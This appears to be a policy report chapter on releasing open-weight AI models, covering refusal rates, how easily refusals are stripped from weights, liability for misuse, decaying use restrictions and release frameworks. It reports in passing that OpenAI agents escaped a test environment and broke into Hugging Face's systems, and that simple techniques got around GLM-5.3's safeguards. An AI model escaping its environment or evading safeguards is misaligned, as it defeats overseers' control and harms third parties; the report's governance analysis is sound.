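The developer of a proprietary model can watermark its output by adding a hidden statistical pattern as the model generates it. The user of an open-weight model controls the software that adds this pattern and can switch it off. Developers can instead include a watermark in the download by training the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, or by adding a faint pattern of noise to the weights. But Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for tracing content can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning, compression or merging two models.

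Another approach needs no planted mark. Researchers compare the weights of two models and test statistically whether one could have come from the other. This could help enforce licences or reveal that a company has built its product on someone else's model. One comparison takes little compute, but checking every pair among just 2,000 models takes about two million comparisons, and people may upload thousands of models to hosting sites in a day. The methods also work less well on merged and distilled models, and when people deliberately hide a model's origin.

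Cryptography might one day let a developer prove to customers that it left certain data out of training, but producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computing power.

### What developers report

Casper and colleagues looked for these safeguards in the documentation of ten popular families of open-weight models released in 2025. The documentation for six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training or ways to trace the model, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing a deliberately altered version. Developers may have done more than they documented, but outsiders can't assess that work.

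Developers more often publish refusal rates. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. In the same comparison, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma-4-31B 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. Large 4 therefore answers about one malicious request in 29, and GLM-5.3 about one in eight. If each request has the same independent chance of success, someone who makes ten different requests to Large 4 has about a 29% chance of getting at least one answer.

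Mistral ran this test on its own model, with prompts from three published test sets (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm). Other testers got very different results on other models. Kimi K3 never refused to attack in the British and American government tests, and GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, refused none of SaferAI's tasks.

The most likely explanation is that the tests use different kinds of requests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 showed that a model's refusals can depend on whether the request states a harmful purpose. Mistral's figure is therefore reasonable evidence that Large 4 refuses people who state a harmful purpose, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse an attacker who describes the job as routine security work.

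### Why a refusal rate says little about a modified copy

A refusal rate applies only to the weights that were tested. If someone changes the weights to remove the refusals, the modified copy may answer almost everything and still be nearly as capable as the original. The refusal rates of Large 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro differ by 46 percentage points in Mistral's test, but modified copies of both might refuse almost nothing. The important difference between them would then be how well each can hack.

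Mistral says it improved both Large 4's ability to reproduce security flaws and its refusals. A modified copy could keep the improved ability but lose the refusals. One person can modify a model and share the result with thousands of others, so attackers don't each have to make the change themselves.

Refusals are still useful because they can stop a careless or impulsive request, and most people use a model as its developer released it, often through a hosting company. But a developer that wants to know what a determined attacker could do has to test a copy with the refusals removed. Thinking Machines did this before releasing Inkling, reasoning that refusals are not "a durable safeguard for an open-weight release". Its altered versions were no more dangerous than open-weight models already available. That result was reassuring, but it depended on the model's limited abilities rather than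 on any safeguard in the weights.

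## Who is answerable when a released model is misused

When someone commits a crime with a downloaded model, the law clearly holds that person responsible. But criminals are hard to find and often cannot repay what they took, so victims have a reason to seek compensation from the developer, the modifier or the hosting site. The law is mostly unsettled on whether they must pay too. No court seems to have ruled yet on a developer's liability for the misuse of weights it released.

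### An invented case

Suppose a French company publishes a language model under the Apache 2.0 licence and forbids fraud in a separate policy on its website. A small company in India fine-tunes the model to write more persuasive sales messages. The fine-tuning also makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the Indian company doesn't notice and uploads the modified model to an American hosting site. Someone downloads it and uses it to write messages that appear to come from a Portuguese bank. A retired teacher in Portugal transfers €20,000 and never gets it back.

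| Party | Could it foresee the harm? | Could it prevent it? | Can the victim identify it? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French developer | Fraud in general, but not this one | Fully only by not releasing the model | Yes, once she knows which model it was | Probably |
| Indian modifier | Yes, if it had tested the refusals | Yes, by repairing them or keeping the model private | Perhaps, through its account on the hosting site | Perhaps not |
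| American hosting site | Only in general, until someone reports the model | It could remove the model, but not existing copies | Yes | Probably |
| Fraudster | Yes | Yes | Often not | Rarely |

The two parties the teacher can most easily find, and that can afford to pay her, knew the least about this fraud. She also has to show which model wrote the messages, which she probably can't do without the fraudster's computer. If she can't show it, she has no claim against anyone who supplied the model.

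### Negligence and the act of a criminal

The teacher's most obvious claim against the three companies is negligence. She would have to prove that a company owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that its carelessness caused her a kind of loss the law compensates. The last requirement is a problem because many legal systems, including those of most American states, restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

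Causation has two requirements. First, the loss must be one that would not have happened without the company's carelessness. The French developer would argue that the fraudster could have used any of a dozen other models, which is the legal version of the argument about marginal risk. Second, the loss must be closely enough connected to the carelessness. American lawyers call this proximate cause, and it depends largely on whether the company could have foreseen that kind of harm.

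*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that this idea is hard to apply to language models because a developer cannot predict what a model will produce in response to a new prompt. It accepts that a developer can foresee harm in general terms, which may be enough to establish a duty of care, but finds that this does not determine how to divide fault among several parties. The French company's own policy shows that it could foresee somebody using its model for fraud.

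The developer's best defence is that a criminal deliberately misused the model. Lawyers call this a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will use this defence when users jailbreak their models, and argues that it should succeed only if the jailbreak was sophisticated. Otherwise, a developer could build weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them. By that standard, the defence looks weak for open-weight models, because people can easily remove their refusals. But the developer can answer that nobody knows how to build refusals that people can't remove.

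Courts sometimes hold a person liable for harm even though someone else's crime directly caused it. A locksmith who gives a stranger the key to someone's house cannot avoid liability on the ground that the stranger committed the burglary, because the risk of burglary is the reason not to hand out keys. The dispute over open weights is partly about whether publishing a model is like handing out that key or like selling a crowbar, which has many lawful uses.

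### The Hand test

To decide whether a company was careless, some courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is its cost, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only part of the harm, only that part counts.

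Suppose the French company could have spent €2 million on extra training and testing that would prevent half of all frauds committed with its model. A million people use the model each year, and one in 100,000 is a fraudster who takes €100,000 a year. The ten fraudsters together take €1 million a year, and the extra training and testing would prevent €500,000 of that.

A company that offered the same model only through an API could launch without the precaution, count the frauds for a year, and add it if they were common. Waiting would be reasonable, because it would put €500,000 at risk, which is less than €2 million. The French company has to decide before the release, because it can't change the copies afterwards. If people use those copies for five years, the precaution would prevent €2.5 million in losses, so the company was careless to leave it out.

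The answer also depends on how many people use the model. The precaution would prevent only €250,000 of losses over five years if the model had 100,000 users a year, but €25 million if it had ten million. The company can't know the number of users, since download counts don't show it, and nobody knows what share of them are fraudsters.

The test has the perverse effect of making it easier for a developer to justify having no safeguards when the available ones are easy to remove. If most fraudsters could strip out the safeguard, so that it prevented 5% of frauds instead of half, it would save only €250,000 over five years, and the company would have no duty to spend €2 million on it.

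Not releasing the model is the only precaution certain to work, but it forgoes all the good the model would have done. If honest users would gain €30 million over five years, and fraud would cost €5 million, the release passes the test. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* questions such calculations, observing that developers confidently predict large benefits while their lawyers insist that the harms are impossible to predict.

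The formula gives almost no guidance on rare catastrophes. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a €10 billion loss justifies spending up to €10 million on precautions, but a 1 in 1,000,000 chance justifies only €10,000, and nobody can estimate such chances well enough to tell which figure is right.

Strict liability avoids these calculations by making the developer pay for the harm however careful it was. But a developer that gives its model away receives little of the benefit. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it might withhold models that do far more good than damage. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan considers liability for misuse in light of these "externalized benefits".

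### Four answers to who should pay

The argument for holding the developer responsible is that it alone could have prevented every later misuse, by not releasing the model. *Operational Agency* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems that infringe copyright, argues that when a developer builds a high-risk system, the resulting harm is the risk the developer created coming true, so the system's own actions do not break the chain of liability. The developer's best reply is that withholding the model would also have stopped every honest user. This reply is strong for a model that writes persuasive emails, because many other models do that too. It is much weaker for the first downloadable model that can break into well-defended networks, because criminals would have no easy substitute if it were withheld.

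Others place the responsibility on whoever uses the model. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, says its developers chose Apache 2.0 over a licence with use restrictions because people who intend to misuse a model may ignore such terms, while responsible users have to work around them. The report separates what the licence permits from the "social and ethical responsibilities" of using the model. This matches the ordinary view that the fraudster is to blame. But if only fraudsters had to pay, most victims would get nothing, and companies would have no financial reason to take even cheap precautions.

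Unlike the fraudster, the Indian company did not intend any harm, but it made the change that weakened the refusals. It could have discovered this by running a few hundred harmful requests before and after the fine-tuning. That check costs very little, so the company was probably careless under the Hand test. Of the three companies, it has the weakest excuse and probably the least money.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, want hosting sites to share the work by removing or restricting models that are repeatedly linked to documented misuse. The best objection is that Hugging Face has more than two million public models and can't test them all. A duty that begins when someone reports a particular model largely meets this objection, because the site then knows which model to check. Section 230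 of the US Communications Decency Act may still protect the site. It shields websites from most liability for what their users post, though it is unsettled whether that covers model weights.

The fourth answer is to divide the loss. *Acting with AI* warns that without a way to do this, either victims go uncompensated or developers face costs they can't predict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, shows the difficulty with a scenario in which three parties could each have easily avoided the loss. An author emails his unpublished novel to a friend, ignoring his publisher's advice to use a link that prevents downloads. The friend uploads it to an AI system to get feedback. The AI company trains on the upload by default, its system reproduces passages, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal.

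In many American states, victims can lose their entire claim because of their share of the fault. If a court there found the Portuguese teacher 40% at fault for not calling her bank, she could recover €12,000 of her €20,000, but at 51% she would get nothing.

Insurance could pay victims without a long argument over shares of liability, and would suit frequent, fairly small frauds. Insurers would struggle with a flaw in a popular model used in thousands of products. Tse and colleagues warn that such a flaw can cause failures in many places at once. An insurer would then face all the claims together. A fund financed by developers and hosting companies has the same weakness, though it could also compensate victims who can't show which model the criminal used.

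### European product liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform*, the 1985 directive is repealed from that date, while British law is unchanged for now. Mistral released Large 4 in October, so the old rules probably govern that version.

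The directive would not help the teacher recover her stolen money, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. If the fraudster had instead used the model to write software that erased her family photographs, she could at least bring a claim.

She would then have to show that the directive applies to the model. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". A Swiss university that publishes a model for research would have a good case for this exclusion. The French company would have a weaker one if it also sells access to the model, because the directive treats a product as on the market when a business supplies it commercially, even for free. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that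 supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial.

The French company might also argue that a file of weights isn't a product. The directive's introductory text, quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers but excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". Weights are somewhat like source code because they do nothing until a program runs them. But they contain everything that makes the model useful or dangerous, so a court may well reject the comparison.

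If the directive does apply, several of its rules favour the victim:

- A manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the damage. The criminal's deliberate act, the developer's best defence in negligence, is therefore much less useful here.
- A contract cannot limit liability towards the injured person. Apache 2.0 and MIT both disclaim liability, but those clauses would not bind the teacher.
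- A court must presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, if the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that it is likely.
- When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can then settle the shares among themselves.

The victim must still convince the court that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. It is far from clear that a model is defective because it wrote a criminal's program on request. She normally has only three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and in general loses her claim after ten years, though people may use copies of a model for longer.

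The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2025, would have been more useful to fraud victims. It would have made it easier, in claims based on fault, to prove that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. In some countries, such claims cover financial losses. LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) explains that victims can still use contract law and national rules on fault, which differ between member states.

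### When a modifier takes the developer's place

Under the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals could meet this test. The French company could then defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model.

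However, under the directive's definition, a manufacturer keeps control if it authorises or consents to a modification by someone else, or if it can supply updates. Apache 2.0 gives everyone permission to modify the model, and the French company can always publish a new version. Read literally, the definition leaves the company in control of every modified copy and so potentially liable for all of them. A court would probably hesitate to apply it that literally, because the company has no practical control over those copies. Until a court decides, a commercial developer can't be sure that a permissive licence passes responsibility to the modifier.

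The EU's AI Act uses a different test for when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a "provider" with their own legal duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Those duties cover only the modification.

Suppose the French model has 50 billion active parameters and the company trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 2 × 10^24. The Indian company fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens, which took about 3 × 10^19 operations. The threshold is almost 70,000 times higher. If a modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead, and the Indian company's fine-tuning would be far below that too.

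The Indian company could therefore count as a manufacturer under one European law but not as a provider under the other. The compute test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small developers from paperwork. But it is a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power. The product liability test is based directly on whether the risk increased, though nobody can be certain of the answer until a court rules.

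### American law

In the United States, most liability rules come from state courts, which are still deciding how to treat AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes a court that treated AI as a product and made clear that liability could extend beyond the company whose app the customer used. If other courts agree, a victim could argue that a model's design was defective or that its developer failed to warn of foreseeable harm. These arguments are more promising for someone injured by a chatbot than for the Portuguese teacher, who never used the model and lost only money.

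Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law covers those who modify a system, so it would apply to the Indian company if the teacher could sue it in California. But neither company would need that defense, because both would blame a human criminal.

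The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relied on that law in September when it sued OpenAI, whose agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The group claims that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In November the State of California also sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was entirely predictable because the company tested dangerous models without proper supervision (Telecompaper, *California sues OpenAI over dangerous AI models*).

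These suits may clarify what a developer should foresee, but they are a poor guide to liability for released weights. OpenAI was running the agents itself and could have stopped them, whereas the French company had no part in running the model that wrote the messages.

Congress may settle some of this by statute. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would apply traditional product liability to AI developers and make deployers liable if they misuse a system and harm someone, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in October 2026, senators from both parties argued for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Neither proposal has become law.

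### Why use policies bind so few people

Developers also set rules of their own, such as use policies, which list what people may not do with a model. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, the page that describes a model on a hosting site, and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21% had a use policy. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

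Even when a use policy exists, Chae and colleagues doubt that it binds many people. An open-source licence relies on copyright, which makes it unlawful to copy a work without permission. Someone who copies the work and breaks the licence's conditions therefore infringes the copyright, even if they never agreed to those conditions. But copyright requires a human author, and software produced the model's weights, so the weights may not be protected. The policy would then have to work as a contract, which requires agreement. American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and the Indian company in the example may never have seen the French company's policy.

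The licence can also contradict the policy. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use the model and lists all the conditions for redistributing it, none of which forbids fraud. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, most of which have an Apache licence, but doesn't mention the policy in their model cards. Chae and colleagues propose a licence written for AI models that includes the use policy, which would remove the contradiction but not the doubt about copyright.

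The developers of Apertus, the Swiss model, require anyone who downloads version 1.5 from Hugging Face to accept the use policy first, and the site records the acceptance, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The record is useful evidence against the person who accepted, but not against someone who gets a copy elsewhere. Apertus also uses Apache 2.0, so the possible contradiction remains.

Some licences restrict how models are used, but *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warns that responsible-AI licences have no legal precedents and may give developers a "false sense of security". Enforcement is also difficult. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits.

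### How restrictions disappear from modified models

When someone fine-tunes a model, the new weights keep most of the original's abilities, but the original's rules on use are not passed on unless the modifier publishes them again. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often modifiers do this. They collected the records of 2.14 million models on Hugging Face and traced which models were made from others. They found 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on use, and almost 134,000 models descended from them.

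The share of descendants that still showed any such restriction halved every 1.31 steps, where a step is one modification, such as fine-tuning or merging. Over four steps, it fell by almost nine-tenths. After one step, 38% of the models had enough public information to determine which rules applied, and after seven steps only 9% did.

Missing licence information seems to be a bigger problem than deliberate changes to licence terms. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 900,000 models and found that the terms had changed in about 8% of fine-tuning cases. But 57% of adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour, had no licence information.

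Licence terms are lost even more often when a programmer builds a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced licences from training data through models to software on GitHub. AI-specific licences, which often restrict use, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used the code-writing model StarCoder, 314 had dropped its terms. Permissive licences survived from training data to application in 95% of cases, which is unsurprising because they impose few conditions.

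These studies track labels, but Xu and colleagues stress that a restriction can still apply in law after every public trace of it has gone. It can also be unclear which models inherit the restriction. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that Creative Commons wrote its licences for creative works, and that "no court has drawn the line" on when a fine-tuned model counts as a derivative.

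Hosting sites could slow the loss of licence information. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which models with missing licence information inherit the restrictions of the models they came from. Many had no ancestor with clear terms, so the rule had no effect on how far down the chain terms could be traced until the site enforced it for more than half of these models. Requiring every model to declare its terms worked better. When the site enforced this for three-quarters of the models with missing information, the traceable chain grew from seven steps to about 20.

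Private rules can affect who pays even when nobody can enforce them directly. The French company's policy against fraud helps the teacher because it is evidence that the company foresaw fraud. If the company's model card warned that fine-tuning can weaken refusals and recommended a test, the company could show that it had taken some care. The Indian company would then find it harder to explain why it never ran the test. The warning protects neither the victim nor the developer if it is left out when the next person uploads the model.

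## How developers and hosting sites can limit a release

A developer has the most control over a model before publishing the weights. It can test the model, change it, choose who gets access or keep it private. Once the weights are public, hosting sites and inference providers can restrict only the copies they hold. In 2026 Z.ai and Mistral both did security testing before a release, but it lasted only a few weeks, and outsiders learned little about what the testers found.

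### From testing to a decision

A developer that wants to decide carefully can go through four steps:

1. Test the model as it stands.
2. Test the most dangerous version that someone else could make from it.
3. Compare the results with what attackers can already get.
4. Publish the weights, delay them, restrict access to them or withhold them.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with simple, inexpensive methods such as multiple-choice questions, because a poor score may be enough to rule out a serious risk. A model that fails a basic virology exam probably doesn't need weeks of expert testing, but one that passes needs harder, more expensive tests.

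For the second step, Tse and colleagues warn that ordinary tests show only the minimum that a modified copy could do. They want developers to attack their own weights with methods such as fine-tuning and merging with other models. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests and then tested what it could do. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss and also trained it in biology, as a determined attacker might. Even that doesn't establish a maximum, because someone with better data or methods could get more out of the same weights.

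The third step is to estimate the marginal risk. Tse and colleagues would base the amount of further work required of the developer on the result. A model that surpasses the best proprietary ones would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified check.

They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the model. This matters because later-stage training can change a model quickly. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, but further training raised its score on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks from known flaws, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai writes that this ability developed faster than it expected.

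### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 applies only to open-weight models near the frontier. It asks developers to judge four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm. Attackers range from ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks to organisations with the resources of an AI developer.
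- **Enabling capability:** what the model could do after a well-resourced attacker had modified it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm, for example because companies repair software quickly or DNA suppliers check their orders.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb.

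Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should cross this threshold at a lower level of ability than a proprietary one. A proprietary developer can refuse access to some attackers, but all of them can download an open-weight model as soon as it is released. One skilled team can also remove the model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

The framework gives no formula, but invented numbers show the reasoning. Suppose 1,000 people each want to try once to use a model for a certain attack, and society can absorb five successes. If an API provider's checks stop 95% of these people, 50 remain, and the model can succeed in up to 10% of attempts. If the weights are public, all 1,000 can try, and the limit falls to 0.5%. Better defences that foil half of the otherwise successful attacks would double both limits.

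The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for maliciously modified copies | Publishes the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take precautions | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted users or an API |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

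This is a sensible order of questions, but two developers could follow it and reach opposite decisions. The framework takes its red lines from a companion document and says that open-weight models need a wider margin of safety, without saying how much wider. It also doesn't specify which test to use when comparing a model with the frontier. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, beating every proprietary model in the comparison. That result would call for an outside audit. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, far below the 78.0% of Anthropic's Fable 5, a gap that might call for only a light check. Tse and colleagues offer some help by telling developers to concentrate on "bottleneck" abilities, which determine whether an attack is possible at all, but developers still have to decide which abilities those are.

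Resilience is harder still to apply. The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but people in every country can download a model as soon as it is released. A developer that judges resilience by a country with well-defended hospitals will publish models that are dangerous for countries whose hospitals are poorly defended.

The framework presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, so the company was partly assessing itself. According to the framework, Z.ai published the full weights after completing the safety evaluations. The framework doesn't specify what result would have stopped the release.

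Nobody outside the company has to confirm that it chose the right zone. The framework recommends review committees, internal audits and, for the most capable models, outside audits, but it names no auditor and no penalty. Voluntary rules have long had this problem. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that outsiders could not verify whether developers followed their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. Meta, for instance, had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework. Once the weights are out, anyone can repeat the tests, which is impossible with a proprietary model, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

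### Three releases compared

| | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 August 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Weights published | 28 August | 29 October | 15 July |
| Outside testers | Selected security partners | Anyone, through an API; security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities, with fewer restrictions | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research |
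| Changes before the weights came out | Added safeguards, according to Z.ai | Better coding and security skills; slightly more refusals | None reported |

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, as Axios reported. The company says it added safeguards that reject malicious requests. The model card lists scores on three hacking benchmarks but no refusal rate or results from the two weeks of testing. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) therefore concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. In Anthropic's later tests, simple techniques often got around the safeguards, which suggests that the delay didn't achieve much.

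The delay also applied only to the larger model, GLM-5.3. On 27 August, a day before releasing that model's weights, Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3-Flash, which it had been testing anonymously as Ox Alpha (TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026)). Flash has less than half as many parameters and a permissive licence. Yet on CyberGym-E2E, where models find and repair memory errors, Flash scored 74% and GLM-5.3 scored 29%, according to figures from Mistral that Stanciuc reports.

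The new safeguards may explain part of this difference. Mistral points out that some leading proprietary models score near zero on a similar test because they refuse to reproduce a flaw. If GLM-5.3 also refused, Z.ai made its large model more cautious and released a smaller one that was more willing to help.

Mistral let the public use Large 4 through its API for 23 days before it published the weights. It gave security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities a version with less moderation and greater hacking ability. This was useful because that version was closer to what an attacker could make from the weights. However, the changes that Stanciuc attributes to early testers have little to do with danger. The testers wanted more control over how long the model thinks, and Mistral added two faster modes.

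Mistral also kept training the model while others were testing it. Over those three weeks, the model's coding improved sharply and its refusal rate for malicious cyber requests rose from 95% to 96.6%, according to Mistral. Anyone who tested only the 6 October version therefore tested a weaker model than the one people could download. The rule proposed by Tse and colleagues would probably require new tests after this much extra training.

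Both companies set a date before the tests began. Z.ai announced a delay of two weeks. Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October, Franzen reported, but missed that date by two days. A fixed date helps customers plan, but it makes a test less likely to change the decision to release. A company that has promised the weights in three weeks can still improve the model's refusals, but it would cancel the release only after a very bad result.

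Thinking Machines published the fullest account of its tests and named the testers. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested whether it would try to deceive or sabotage. Their findings matched the company's conclusion that Inkling added no material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Inkling was an easier case than GLM-5.3 because stronger models were already available for download.

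The company's policy for future models, published on 31 July, is more ambitious. Access would start with a limited group, widen to a monitored public service and perhaps end with a downloadable model. At each stage, the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop, but it promises a more detailed framework. Until that framework is published, the policy has the same gap as the one from Concordia AI and Z.ai.

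### Whether a delay of weeks is enough

In a delay of two or three weeks, a developer can train a model to refuse more requests, but it can't filter the training data and retrain the model from scratch, since Mistral needed about two months to train Large 4. The safeguards a developer can add in a few weeks are mostly the easiest to remove.

Defenders need time to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them. If they repair a flaw within a week, and half of the users who still need the fix install it each week after that, then half of users are still exposed after a 14-day delay, about a fifth after 23 days, and fewer than one in a thousand after 90 days. These figures are optimistic, because real users update less regularly and some never do.

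The amount of repair work also matters. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Many such projects are maintained by volunteers, who can't repair hundreds of serious flaws in a fortnight.

Two weeks is therefore too short for most defenders, unless they started earlier with a proprietary model of similar ability. Anthropic's selected partners had been using Mythos Preview since April, so Z.ai's delay gave them two weeks on top of about four months. Other organisations may have had only two weeks' warning, though according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, they could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API before the weights came out. A developer could help these organisations more by publishing its test results at the start of the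 delay, so they would at least know which kinds of attack to expect.

### Alternatives to an open download

A developer can offer many of the benefits of open weights without publishing the weights, but each alternative lacks something that users of open-weight models want.

A developer can give vetted researchers full access to the weights on its own machines. They can then study the model's internal calculations, which an API doesn't show. Thinking Machines notes that researchers working with open weights discovered how shallow trained refusals are, including that they depend largely on the first few tokens of an answer. Vetted access would allow some of this work to continue, but the developer would choose the researchers and might exclude its critics.

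Another option is a fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines sells one called Tinker, which lets customers train a model on their own data with their own methods while the weights stay with the provider. The provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. This suits a business that mainly wants a model adapted to its work, but not a government that fears losing access, because the provider can still switch the model off. Customers can also use such a service to train a model to refuse fewer requests, so it carries more risk than an ordinary API.

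A gated download gives the file only to approved users. They keep most of the advantages of open weights, but the restriction fails completely if one of them shares the file. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Meta gated the first Llama in 2023, and the files were public within about a week. Gating can therefore work for a few dozen laboratories with good security, but is unlikely to work for a popular product.

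A developer can also withhold a dangerous ability and publish the rest of the model. eWeek reports that Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3's sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. A developer can do this on a hosted service by filtering requests, but the model card published with the weights still lists an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, so the downloadable model apparently had the ability too. To keep it out, Z.ai would have had to train a version without it.

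OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This restriction is more lasting than Z.ai's, which ended when the company published the weights. Registration can exclude defenders who have a good reason to use the model but can't prove it quickly. Tse and colleagues mention a future alternative, in which a chip runs encrypted weights only with an authorised key. Nobody has demonstrated this for a model near the frontier.

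### When a rival publishes anyway

Developers often object that restraint achieves nothing if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model. Özcan and colleagues confirm that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing. The cautious company then loses users, although attackers can still get a similar model.

This objection is much stronger for developers that trail the leader than for the leader itself. If Thinking Machines had withheld Inkling, attackers could have used any of several stronger models. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, attackers would have had no equal substitute. Amazon's Ergo, released four weeks later, was still about three months behind Moonshot's model. Unfortunately, the leader also has the most to gain from publishing first.

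Even a temporary advantage for defenders is useful, since every month gives people time to install fixes. Waiting may also hurt a developer less than it fears. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks in a very competitive market, and by early September Hugging Face was showing more than 410,000 downloads of it. But that delay was short, so it is weak evidence of how a six-month delay would affect a developer.

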